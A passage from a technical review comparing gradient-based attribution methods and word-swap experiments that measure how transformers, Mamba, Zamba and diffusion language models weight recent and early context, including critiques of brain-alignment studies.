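The input determines $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as well as what the layer writes. The gradient includes the effects of changing these three quantities, which add an extra term to the total. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat all three as constants, which makes the layer a linear recurrence for a given text.

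The gate multiplies the output of the recurrence by another function of the same input. After the other two corrections, both factors are linear in the input, so their product is quadratic and Gradient × Input doubles the score, as it does for $x^2$. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which restores the right total. The rest of the method is ordinary Gradient × Input.

Treating the decay factors as constants leaves out part of a word's effect, as treating attention weights as constants does in a transformer. MambaLRP scores a word for what it writes into the memory but not for what it erases. If "stove" erased most of the name, its score would not reflect that. The influence score includes both effects, so its profile can differ from MambaLRP's even for the same model and text.

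Rezaei Jafari and colleagues first checked conservation in Mamba-130M. The sum of the Gradient × Input scores was often far from the model's output, whereas MambaLRP's was close, with the remaining difference due to constant bias terms that belong to no word. They then tested faithfulness by perturbing words in order of their scores and recording the logit of the predicted class. If the scores are good, perturbing the highest-scoring words first should lower the logit quickly, and perturbing the lowest-scoring words first should leave it nearly unchanged. The measure is the area between the two curves, so higher is better. These are the results for Mamba-1.4B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews by sentiment and medical biographies by occupation:

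| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.11 | −0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.38 | −2.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 1.07 |
| Hidden attention, rollout | 0.43 | 1.08 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.63 | 3.01 |
| MambaLRP | 1.25 | 4.23 |

Gradient × Input did no better than a random order, and SmoothGrad, with 30 noisy copies, did worse. Integrated Gradients was better than random, but MambaLRP scored four to six times as high. Completeness guarantees that the Integrated Gradients scores add up to the right total, but that evidently isn't enough to rank the words well in this model. Of MambaLRP's three corrections, the one for the recurrence mattered most. In an ablation test, removing it lowered the score on film reviews from 1.98 to 0.58.

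The two tests measure different things, which may explain why MambaLRP succeeds here but scored 0.40 on the copying task. Perturbing words measures their effect on a classifier's final output. The copying test checks whether scores match the expected pairs of tokens, and most of the scores MambaLRP was compared with came from the single layer that does the copying. A method that follows relevance through the whole network could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

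Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to measure how far back Mamba-130M draws on a text. They took 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens from a question-answering benchmark, had the model generate ten more tokens for each document, and recorded how far back the ten most relevant tokens were for each new token. Most were among the last few tokens, but some came from all parts of the context. For instance, when the model gave 1972 as the year of an album's release, the relevant tokens included dates from earlier in the text.

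Llama-3, a transformer with 8 billion parameters, drew more on tokens at middle distances, though it also favoured the end of the text. Llama-2 spread its relevance more evenly, but its output was nonsense beyond about 4,000 tokens, and many of the tokens it relied on were line breaks and start markers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that both Mamba and transformers can use distant information. The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to architecture, since Llama-3 is about 60 times the size of the Mamba model. Counting the top ten tokens also ignores the size of their scores, so a token 6,000 places back counts as much as the latest one even if its score is far smaller.

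## Gradient attributions compared across transformers, Mamba and Zamba

In the comparison of Mamba-130M with Llama-3, the Llama model was about 60 times larger. Proietti and colleagues make a fairer comparison, using five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters that all read the same texts. They report that when predicting the next word, all five models favour the latest words in the context most, but also the first ones. Mamba's reliance on the first words is surprising, because influence in a state-space layer should fade exponentially with distance.

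Proietti and colleagues mainly asked whether the words that help a model predict the next word also help researchers predict a reader's brain activity from the model's hidden states. The first version of the paper (2025) used Gradient × Input on all five models and Integrated Gradients only on Llama3.2-1B and Gemma-2B. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and the revised paper extends Integrated Gradients to the other three models and adds SmoothGrad.

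### Texts, targets and layers

The main text is chapter 9 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (5,176 words), which eight people read in a brain scanner, one word every half second. The scanner recorded an image every two seconds, so each image covers about four words. The second dataset has recordings of nine people reading and listening to autobiographical stories from the podcast *The Moth Radio Hour*. Proietti and colleagues used only the reading sessions.

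For each image, the model reads the preceding text and predicts the next word. The attribution target is the cross-entropy loss on that word, averaged over its tokens if it has several. The chapter yields roughly 1,300 predictions, one per image. Each context merges the 640-word contexts of all the words shown during four images, which should come to about 655 words. The plots extend to distance 736, so contexts that long are presumably exceptions.

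Gradient × Input is the main method because Integrated Gradients takes much longer. Running time is an obstacle for the brain task, where even Gradient × Input took eleven and a half days for Mamba-1.4B on one GPU. For next-word prediction on the same chapter, Mamba took eight minutes with Gradient × Input and a little over three hours with Integrated Gradients, so running time is a poor reason to base the next-word comparison on Gradient × Input.

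To study depth, they divided each model into thirds and picked the layer in each third whose hidden states best predicted brain activity. Counting from 1, these are the layers they chose, with each layer's depth as a percentage of the whole network:

| Model | Layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B | 18 | 6 (33%) | 10 (56%) | 13 (72%) |
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 6 (33%) | 7 (39%) | 13 (72%) |
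| Llama3.2-1B | 16 | 5 (31%) | 10 (63%) | 13 (81%) |
| Mamba-1.4B | 48 | 16 (33%) | 30 (63%) | 33 (69%) |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 38 | 12 (32%) | 18 (47%) | 31 (82%) |

The names "early", "middle" and "late" are a little misleading, because every "early" layer is at the end of its model's first third and no "late" layer is in the last sixth. The early and middle layers are one layer apart in Gemma-2B and 14 apart in Mamba-1.4B, whose middle and late layers are only three apart. The results therefore cover the central half of each network, at uneven intervals.

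### Peaks at both ends of the context

With Gradient × Input, the words that together hold 60% of the attribution are clustered near the start and end of the context in all five models. The paper's main text calls the peak at the start secondary, but an appendix describes it as higher than the peak at the end in Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Zamba2-1.2B.

When Proietti and colleagues kept only the words that hold the top 10% of attribution, the recency peak dominated and the centre of mass moved much closer to the latest word. The opening words therefore seldom have the highest scores, but they enter the selection when the threshold rises to 60% or 80%. The podcast stories showed the same pattern, with almost only recent words at 10% and a peak at each end at the higher thresholds.

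Shortening the context gives good evidence that the primacy peak depends on a word's position at the start of the context. Proietti and colleagues cut the context to 80 words for Llama3.2-1B and Gemma-2B. The recency peak covered the latest five words, and a smaller peak appeared at distances 75 to 80, the new start of the context. In the longer contexts, words at those distances were well inside the text and had no such peak, so distance alone can't explain it.

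The scores of recent words were otherwise stable. The rankings of the last 80 words in the short and long contexts had a correlation of about 0.8. Both models in this check are transformers, so the check does not show whether a primacy peak in Mamba or Zamba2 would also move.

The researchers tested whether high-scoring words matter to the prediction by replacing them with random words from the same chapter. Replacing the top 1% more than doubled the loss in every model. This confirms that the highest scores fall on important words, but those words are mostly recent, and putting a random word just before the prediction would harm almost any language model's performance. The test provides little evidence about whether the opening words matter, or about the many low-scoring words that determine how wide the spread is. Replacing only the opening words, and comparing the damage with that from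 replacing words in the middle, would test the primacy peak directly.

The revised study also includes Gemma-7B and an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B. Gemma-7B allows a comparison of sizes within one family of transformers. The study includes no larger Mamba or Zamba2 model, so it does not test whether the architectures would still resemble one another at a larger scale.

### Brain alignment as a contrast

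Brain alignment measures how well a linear model can predict brain activity from a language model's hidden states. For each reader, Proietti and colleagues fitted a regression from the hidden states at one layer to the activity in every voxel (a small cube of the scanned brain), and measured the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on text not used in the fitting. They then attributed the squared prediction error to the input words, using gradients computed back through the regression and the layers below it.

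The words that matter for next-word prediction and brain alignment are mostly different. At thresholds up to 10%, the number of important words shared by the two tasks, divided by the number of distinct words in their two sets combined, was between 0.1 and 0.2. If each set had ten words, a value of 0.16 would mean about three were shared. Words that carry syntactic information were more important for next-word prediction, while meaning and story features such as characters and emotions were more important for brain alignment. Brain alignment also had a broader recency peak and a much weaker primacy peak.

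Proietti and colleagues suggest that the brain can adjust its reliance on early context more flexibly, but their method would itself produce part of this contrast. Blood flow responds to a word several seconds late, so the regression uses hidden states from four images, or about 16 words. Each of those words ends its own 640-word context, and Proietti and colleagues add up an input word's scores over all these contexts. A sharp recency peak at the end of each context would therefore become a plateau about 16 words wide in the total. In the 80-word check, the broad peak was at about 12 words.

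The starts of the contexts are staggered in the same way, which would flatten a sharp primacy peak. The peak may be weaker still because the regression uses hidden states from well before the last layer, and in theory the first word's share grows with each layer of a transformer. The tasks would be easier to compare if both used a single context and the same range of layers.

### How spread changes with depth

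Proietti and colleagues found that attribution spread, measured in words, shrinks from the early layer to the late layer for next-word prediction but grows for brain alignment. The spread for next-word prediction is wider than for brain alignment at the early layer and narrower at the middle and late layers.

This holds for both datasets. An appendix summary in the revised paper contradicts the main text about the early layers, but the word counts support the main text, so the summary is probably a mistake.

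They explain the wide early spread by saying that next-word prediction relies on highly local cues that early layers already capture, such as words that often occur together and words that repeat. But relying on local cues seems more likely to narrow the spread. If "shook hands" is enough to predict "with", two words hold most of the attribution and the count should be small. A repeated word can be far from its first occurrence, which might widen the spread, but then the cue isn't local in distance.

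The trend with depth may instead come from how the scores were computed. Both versions of the paper describe next-word attribution as running from the output loss to the input words, which would give the same result whichever layer was chosen. Since the spread does change with depth, the choice of layer must affect the calculation in a way the paper doesn't describe.

The scores may belong to hidden states at the chosen layer and measure how much each position contributes to the final output. In the three-token network used earlier, the number of positions needed to reach 60% of the output falls from two at the embeddings to one after the first layer. Brain alignment instead measures how much each input word contributes to a hidden state. By that measure, the count in the same network rises from one to two by the second layer. The network therefore shows both reported trends, although it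 has learned nothing about syntax or meaning.

They may instead have applied the model's output layer directly to the hidden states at the chosen depth. Training adapts the output layer to the final hidden states, so its predictions from early ones would often be poor. Many small, noisy scores would then raise the word count at early layers, and the count would fall as the hidden states approached their final form. Under either reading, a shrinking spread is weak evidence about whether the cues are local.

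Proietti and colleagues also report the spread only as an average over models, three of which are transformers. If the count fell from 100 words to 60 in each transformer but rose from 60 to 80 in Mamba and Zamba2, the average would still fall from 84 to 68. Their significance tests compare contexts rather than models, so they don't rule out such a difference between models. Neighbouring contexts share nearly all their words, so 1,300 of them are much weaker evidence than 1,300 separate texts.

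How the spread changes with depth in Mamba and Zamba2 is therefore unknown. Layer conductance is clearly defined at every depth, but Rahimi and colleagues applied it only to transformers.

### Mamba's missing primacy peak

Mamba-1.4B has a primacy peak with Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad but not with Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients can be unstable on Mamba, which is a reason to give its result less weight, but agreement between the other two methods may not be enough to show that the peak is real.

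The two methods aren't independent, however. Proietti and colleagues compute the last step of Integrated Gradients at the real input, so with a zero baseline and a single step the result would be exactly Gradient × Input. The gradient at the real input counts for 5% of the average in the 20-step version and 20% in the five-step version they used for SmoothGrad. Using fewer steps therefore brings the SmoothGrad scores closer to Gradient × Input, apart from any effect of the added noise. Running the five-step version without noise would show whether the smoothing or the smaller number of steps brings the peak back.

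Integrated Gradients also did better than the other two methods when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested them on a fine-tuned Mamba-1.4B. Those tests used text classification, so the methods might rank differently on next-word prediction. Still, of the three methods, only the two that did badly on this model produce the primacy peak.

The theory allows a peak at the start but gives no reason to expect one. Older contents of a state-space layer's memory have decayed more, so an early word can outweigh a later one in any part of that memory only if the layer wrote it in more strongly. A layer could do this for the opening words, perhaps through the few long-memory channels that carry the first fact in Falcon Mamba's recall tests. But Wang and colleagues found no peak at the start in Mamba's influence scores, which use the gradient without multiplying it by the input.

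Differences in word embeddings are unlikely to explain why multiplying by the input would create the peak. The window slides along the chapter, so most words appear at the start of some contexts and in the middle of others, and any effect of a word's embedding alone should largely average out. The peak more likely comes from how gradients align with embeddings at the start of the window, or from other differences between the two experiments, such as the text and the target.

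The evidence for a primacy peak is thus much weaker in Mamba than in the transformers. Gemma-2B and Llama3.2-1B still show the peak with Integrated Gradients, and in both models it moves when the context is shorter. Mamba is also the only one of the five models without attention, so the lack of a peak with Integrated Gradients may reflect a real architectural difference that Gradient × Input obscures.

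### Llama's oscillations

The other exception is Llama3.2-1B's brain-alignment attributions on the Harry Potter chapter, which have several separate peaks at different distances instead of one broad recency peak. Its next-word attributions have the usual peaks at the two ends of the context, so this pattern doesn't affect the comparison of architectures on next-word prediction.

The oscillations first looked like a stable property of the model because they appeared with both Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, and for all eight readers. The agreement between readers is weak evidence, though, because the model and text were always the same and only the regression and brain recordings differed. In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Proietti and colleagues concluded that Llama integrates context in a structurally distinct way for brain prediction.

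Further checks count against that conclusion. The oscillations disappear with SmoothGrad, with 80-word contexts and on the podcast stories. They also do not appear in Qwen2-1.5B, a transformer that shares rotary positional encoding and several other design features with Llama. The main text suggests that the pattern depends on the input text and the context length.

Neither noise nor the text easily explains the peaks. Independent noise should largely average out over more than a thousand contexts. An unusual word would appear at almost every distance as the window slid along the chapter, so its effect should spread out. Peaks at fixed distances suggest an effect of position, but position alone should have produced peaks with the podcast stories too. The oscillations are best treated as an unexplained result from one model, one text and one context length.

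### Whether the architectures share one pattern

Proietti and colleagues plot how often words at each distance are selected, not how much attribution they receive. Two models can therefore have identical plots and still rely on the opening words to very different degrees.

Take two models that each read 100 words. In both, the 98 words in the middle share 40% of the attribution evenly.

| | Latest word | First word | Words in the top-60% set | Centre of mass of that set |
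|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | Latest and first | 49.5 |
| Model B | 55% | 5% | Latest and first | 8.25 |

The plots would have the same two peaks at the same heights, even though the first word has six times as much attribution in model A. The centre of mass, which Proietti and colleagues mark on their plots, does differ between the models. But it also moves when attribution shifts between the middle and the end, so it can't replace a plot of the scores. Similar peaks in Mamba and a transformer are therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' measurements, which showed faster decay in Mamba than in Pythia.

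However, plotting shares can't turn steady decay into a primacy peak. If each word had 99% of the attribution of the word after it, the latest 92 words of a 640-word context would hold 60% of the total, and the selection would include no words from the opening. Opening words are selected ahead of middle words only if they have higher scores. The plot may therefore hide how small Mamba's primacy peak is, but whether the peak exists at all depends on the attribution method.

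There is better evidence that the architectures are similar in brain alignment itself. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, found no significant difference in average alignment between the transformers, Mamba and Zamba2, though they note that the limited context in current brain datasets could hide a difference. *Scaling and Context Steer LLMs Along the Same Computational Path*, which compares 17 models with the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook, also finds consistent alignment across transformers and recurrent models.

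Proietti and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states using kernel CKA, a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. Mamba scored 0.97 with Zamba2 and 0.95 with Llama3.2-1B. Falcon3-1B was the outlier, scoring 0.68 with Llama and 0.63 with Mamba, even though Falcon and Llama are both transformers.

Similar hidden states don't imply similar attributions, because two models can reach the same state by drawing on different words. If "Ilse Brandt" appeared twice in the lighthouse story, one model might take the name from the first mention and another from the second. The gap between Falcon and Llama shows how much two transformers can differ. The comparison includes only one state-space model and one hybrid, so it can't distinguish the effects of their architectures from the peculiarities of Mamba-1.4B and Zamba2-1.2B themselves.

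## Gradient attributions layer by layer in transformers

The five-model comparison did not show how a model's use of earlier words changes with depth. Rahimi and colleagues studied this in four transformers (GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B) using layer conductance, which scores how much of the final prediction passes through each position at a given layer. Recency bias grew steadily from the early layers to the last, while a slight primacy bias faded. This pattern is partly a result of how transformers make predictions.

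### A window that slides along the text

Rahimi and colleagues used two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific texts, about 5,900 words in total. The model reads ten words and predicts the next one, then the window moves forward one word. In the lighthouse passage, "shook" would start as the last of the ten words and move one place earlier in each new window until it dropped out.

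Every word passes through every position, except for a few words at the start and end of the text. In *Pie Man*, a story of 957 words, about 99% of the words that appear in the first position also appear in the last. A higher average score at the last position therefore can't be due to different words appearing there.

Even with the sliding window, a word's usefulness for prediction still depends on how far back it is. When "shook" is the latest word and the model has to predict "hands", "shook" is an excellent clue. Nine words later, it is probably a poor clue to the next word. Rahimi and colleagues therefore added a control in which they shuffled all the words of *Pie Man*, so that neighbouring words no longer belonged together.

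Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, chose a ten-word window to cover about one second of speech, because other researchers had decoded upcoming words from brain activity up to a second before listeners heard them. But at the average pace of *Pie Man*, which lasts just over seven minutes, ten words take more than four seconds, so the choice of ten is best treated as a convention.

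### How fast recency builds up

In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions hold about 0.3 to 0.4 of the conductance, compared with 0.2 if it were evenly spread. Their share rises with depth to nearly all of the total in the last layer. The share of the first two positions is largest in the early layers and shrinks from there.

After the final layer, all the attribution must fall on the last position, because a transformer computes its prediction from that position alone. In the three-token example, attribution also shifted toward more recent tokens through the earlier layers.

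A slightly larger example shows roughly how much of the curve needs no explanation. The network has 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, and reads ten one-token words. In each layer, every position keeps 90% of its own vector and takes the other 10% from the plain average of all positions up to and including itself. The positions then have these shares of the final output:

| Depth | Last two positions | First two positions |
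|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| After layer 3 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| After layer 6 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| After layer 9 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| After layer 12 | 1 | 0 |

This network is untrained and its attention favours no position, yet recency rises from 0.40 to 1, while primacy is strongest early and then disappears. The starting value of 0.40 depends on the 10%, which is only an illustration. With 20%, the last two positions would hold just 0.14 after layer 1, but both trends would keep the same direction.

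So the rise alone is weak evidence of a learned bias toward recent words. A rise much faster or slower than a network's mixing strength implies would be better evidence. Repeating the measurement on copies of the four models with random weights would provide a baseline.

Wu and colleagues' theorem states that deeper layers draw more and more on the first token. The result doesn't contradict this either, because the theorem covers the path from the input to a layer, while conductance covers the path from that layer to the output.

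### When the last position has what it needs

Another way to find out how quickly information gathers at the last position is to corrupt the hidden states at the other positions. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens at one layer with random vectors of the same length, then ran the remaining layers. They asked three 32-layer transformers (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B) for the capitals of 194 countries. The models did as well as usual when the replacement was made in roughly the top 30% of the layers, but performed almost at chance when it was made much earlier.

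Another experiment replaced the hidden state of "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with that of "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came at an early enough layer, but in the top third of the layers they still answered "Rome", because the last position had already received the information about the country.

In a less disruptive version of the experiment, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the earlier tokens' representations at one layer and used them in all later layers. For the capitals, the models still performed well when the freeze covered about the top half of the network. This shows only that the earlier positions needed no further processing there. The last position could still have been reading from them, because freezing leaves their information available.

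In other tasks, models need earlier tokens until later layers. On single-digit arithmetic, Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, tolerated random vectors only in about the top 10% of its layers. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, Mistral matched its normal score only with freezing from layer 30 of 32. With random vectors, neither Mistral nor Yi fully recovered its normal score at any layer, although Llama2 did after 25 to 27 layers.

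Late copying could explain the difference between the two question tasks. The capital of Italy isn't in the prompt, so the model needs only the country's name to recall it, but a SQuAD answer has to come from the paragraph. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports that copying an entity from the context activates a highly specialised group of late layers, which depend on the surrounding tokens to direct their attention. A transformer might therefore copy the name in its late layers when predicting "Ilse" after "shook hands with". Average conductance over ten-word windows would rarely show this, because most predictions involve no copying and the name would usually lie outside the window.

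### What the agreement between texts shows

In all four models, the average profiles of different texts had a mean correlation above 0.99 at every layer. Even the scrambled story had a profile much like the others, with similar peaks at both ends. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the profiles reflect structure inside the model.

When one position dominates, two profiles can have a correlation this high and still differ in important ways at the other positions. Suppose that in one text the last word has 64% of the conductance and the other nine have 4% each. In a second text, the last word again has 64%, but the first has 8% and the remaining eight have 3.5% each. Only the second profile has a clear primacy peak, yet the correlation between the two is 0.997.

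In the early layers the same test is harder to pass. If the last word has 25%, the one before it 10%, and the other eight share the rest evenly, raising the first word to 15% and lowering the other seven to compensate reduces the correlation to about 0.91. The agreement in early layers is therefore evidence that the profile varies little between texts, whereas in late layers the last position alone almost guarantees agreement.

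The correlations also compare averages over hundreds of windows, which hide differences between individual predictions. Averaging 900 independent windows would shrink random variation by a factor of 30, though the real factor is smaller because the windows overlap and so aren't independent. The averages for two texts could therefore agree even if a window's content has a large effect on which words matter for one prediction.

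Shuffling the story's words is the most informative control, because the most recent word is then no more useful for prediction than the others. The recency bias that remains could still come from training, since nearby words were usually the best predictors in the training text.

### Function words and content words

Rahimi and colleagues also found that function words, such as "with", "the" and "her", had a stronger recency bias, while content words, such as "lighthouse" and "shook", had a stronger primacy bias.

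They built separate profiles for function words and content words and compared the shares at the two ends. To test the differences, they shuffled the labels among the words 1,000 times and recalculated the profiles each time. They reported a difference at a given depth only if it was significant in all four models and had the same sign in each. This strict rule guards against results peculiar to one model, but all four models processed the same texts, so the differences could still be specific to those texts.

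The finding is plausible. A function word mostly constrains the grammar of what comes next. For example, a noun phrase is likely after "with". A few words later that constraint no longer applies, while a content word such as "lighthouse" still indicates the topic. Differences in the early layers also make sense, because hidden states there still largely represent their own words.

Another possible explanation is that the conductances in a layer add up to the change in the target logit, which varies with the word the model has to predict. If words that follow "of" or "in" tend to have higher logits than words that follow nouns, function words would get more conductance in the last position than elsewhere for that reason alone. Comparing function and content words that precede equally predictable words would test for this, which shuffling the labels does not.

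Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri found that early layers of GPT-2 mattered more for content words and later layers for function words. They averaged over positions, so their result measures the importance of each layer but not recency or primacy.

### From ten words to long contexts

The first two words of a ten-word window are at distances 8 and 9, which would put them among the most recent 2% of a 640-word context. Their slight advantage in the short window must therefore come from being first, like the peak that moved when Proietti and colleagues shortened the context. The size of the peak in a short window can't be assumed for a long context, where hundreds of words in the middle compete with the opening.

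To check whether window length affected the results, Rahimi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50-word windows on the two stories and the scrambled control. Recency again rose with depth, primacy was weak and faded, and the profiles still had correlations above 0.99. Differences between word types appeared only in the early layers, in a test that excluded Llama-3.

The last 20% is two words in the short window and ten in the long one, so the fractions in the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. Equal fractions would mean that attribution had spread over five times as many words. Even the 50-word window covers little more than the lighthouse passage, so it can't show how a model treats a name from several pages earlier.

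### Models trained to fill in masked words

All four models learned by predicting the next word, and this training might itself teach a model to favour recent words. Masked-diffusion language models allow a partial test of this. They learn to restore tokens that have been replaced by a mask, using the words on both sides, and their attention has no causal mask.

In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) compared two such models with autoregressive ones, which generate text from left to right. They paired LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, with Llama3-8B, which has a similar architecture. They paired Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were the starting point for Dream's training. Each prompt had 50 solved examples and a question with a one-token answer. Ten examples illustrated the relevant rule, such as "choose the adjective", and the other 40 were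 distractors.

The examples were shuffled 30 times, and each input embedding's attribution was the length of the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to that embedding. When the question came at the end of the prompt, all the models had U-shaped attribution profiles. The diffusion models' profiles were more even, especially those of the base versions, which had no instruction tuning.

It is hard to say how much more even they were, because Piskorz and colleagues rescaled the scores for each model and dataset to run from 0 to 1. Scores of 10, 10.5 and 11 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do scores of 1, 5.5 and 10. The rescaled profiles can show where the peaks are and how the values between them are distributed, but not how large the peaks were relative to the other original scores.

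When the question moved to the middle or the start of the prompt, the largest gradients moved with it. Diffusion models therefore favour words near the mask, even when those are not the latest words. The two can't be separated in an autoregressive model, where the latest word is always the one nearest to the prediction. Accuracy followed a similar pattern. With the ten relevant examples grouped in one block, both diffusion models did best when the block was close to the question.

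A model can therefore develop a bias towards nearby words without next-word training. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the diffusion objective encourages the same bias because it weights the loss on each masked token by $1/p$, where $p$ is the chance of masking. A token gets a weight of 10 when 10% of the text is masked, when the neighbouring words are usually enough to predict it, and a weight of about 1.1 when 90% is masked. But a text with 10% masked has a ninth as many tokens to restore as one with 90% masked, so on average the two get the same total weight in the loss. The weighting may matter less than how informative nearby words are.

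Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, also found a bias towards nearby text in LLaDA-8B. They placed evidence on both sides of a gap in synthetic documents, and accuracy fell steadily as the evidence moved further away. Disabling the quarter of attention heads in each layer that attended furthest did more harm than disabling the quarter that attended nearest, especially when the evidence was distant. The model can thus use distant text through a subset of its heads, but less reliably than nearby text.

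The comparison between Llama and LLaDA changes the attention mask along with the objective, and probably the training data too, so it can't isolate any one of them. Dream is a poor test of the objective for another reason. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way. In Qwen2.5 and Dream, the states changed substantially from one token to the next at all depths. In LLaDA they did so mainly in the later layers. Dream seems to have kept much of what it inherited from Qwen2.5, despite its diffusion training. (Goel and colleagues call these changes recency bias too, but they aren't attributions.)

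The peak at the start of LLaDA's gradient profile is harder to explain, because theories of primacy rely on the causal mask, which LLaDA doesn't have. The peak may not affect its answers much, since its accuracy declined steadily as the relevant examples moved towards the start. Gradient size was also a poor guide to the effect on accuracy when Piskorz and colleagues appended superfluous mask tokens to the prompt. In both Dream and LLaDA, the gradients on these tokens were far larger than those on ordinary tokens, but the masks lowered accuracy by 23 to 27 percentage points in LLaDA and only 6 to 8 in Dream.

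Changing the training task while keeping the model type fixed gives clearer evidence about recency. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to repeat only the last few items favoured the end of the list. Models that had to repeat the whole list in any order recalled nearly all of it and tended to begin with the first items. Both groups used the same causal mask, so the preference for recent items came from what the task required. A recurrent network trained on whole lists also favoured the start, but T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions, did not. The T5 result agrees with LLaDA's accuracy but not with its gradients.

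## Word-swap experiments: how far one changed word reaches inside a model

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's embedding, while replacing the word makes a larger change. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped words and measured how the model's activations changed at later positions. The effect drops steeply over the next few words and then fades very slowly. The slow decline makes up more of the effect in deeper layers.

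### The swap procedure

Suppose "stove" in the lighthouse passage becomes "chimney". The model reads both versions, so each unit (one entry of a layer's hidden state) has two values at every position. The values are identical before the swapped word, because a causal model can't see ahead. From there on they can differ: at the swapped word itself (distance 0), at "smoked" (distance 1) and as far as "with" (distance 22). Averaging the absolute differences over $I$ texts and $K$ swaps gives

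$$\theta(\Delta) = \frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|a_i[k+\Delta] - a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\right|$$

where $a_i[j]$ is the unit's value at position $j$ of text $i$, and the star marks its value when word $k$ is different. Skrill and Norman-Haignere divide the result by $\theta(0)$, which was always the largest value, so every curve starts at 1. The curve is the unit's integration window, a term from neuroscience for the stretch of input that affects a neuron's response.

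The researchers mainly used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and 600-word passages from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. They removed punctuation and capitalization. To keep the swaps plausible, they drew each replacement from the five words that another model, BigBird RoBERTa, ranked most likely in that position, excluding the original. The procedure needs no gradients or attention weights, so it would work on any language model with accessible hidden states.

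The window covers the path from the input words to a layer, so it can widen with depth even though conductance narrows.

### An exponential plus a power law

Skrill and Norman-Haignere fitted seven types of curve to the windows. The best fit at every layer they tested was a mixture of a power law and an exponential:

$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The parameter $c$ is the power law's share at distance 0, and higher values of $a$ and $b$ mean faster decay. A mixture of two exponentials has three parameters as well but fitted worse, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the result. All three parameters changed across GPT-2's layers:

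| Parameter | Median in an earlier layer | Median in a later layer |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, power-law share at distance 0 | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| $a$, power-law decay | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| $b$, exponential decay | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

The exponential part shrinks by a factor of about 80 with each word when $b = 4.386$, and by a factor of about 2 when $b = 0.697$. The power-law part halves each time $\Delta + 1$ doubles when $a = 1.022$, but $\Delta + 1$ has to roughly quadruple to halve it when $a = 0.512$.

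These medians come from different layers, so no single layer need have all three values in either column. Combining each column into one curve still gives a rough picture of an early and a late window:

| Distance | Early, power law | Early, exponential | Late, power law | Late, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 0.274 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.011 | 0.192 | 0.362 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 0.090 |
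| 10 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| 500 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Total, 0 to 599 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 12.3 | 1.4 |

In the late window, the exponential part starts almost three times as large as the power law but is smaller by distance 3. Summed over the whole text, the power law is more than eight times as large as the exponential part. For GPT-2's actual last layer, Skrill and Norman-Haignere report a factor of 20.

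Such a factor depends on the length of the text, because the power law's total keeps growing with length when $a$ is below 1. If the late window above covered only 60 words, the ratio would be about 2.6.

Each swap at a distance of 100 or more has less than 3% of the effect of a swap at distance 0, but together these swaps make up more than half of the late window's total. Hundreds of small absolute differences can add up to a large total, as they do with absolute attribution scores, so this doesn't mean that the model draws mostly on distant words.

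Skrill and Norman-Haignere repeated the analysis on the original LLaMA, which is much larger than GPT-2, and on RoBERTa, which learned to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The same mixture fitted LLaMA best at every layer. LLaMA's windows also widened with depth, mostly because $c$ changed, while the two decay rates stayed much the same. RoBERTa's windows extended equally in both directions, with trends like those in GPT-2. This agrees with the evidence from masked-diffusion models that a preference for nearby words doesn't require next-word training.

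### Windows that follow sentence boundaries

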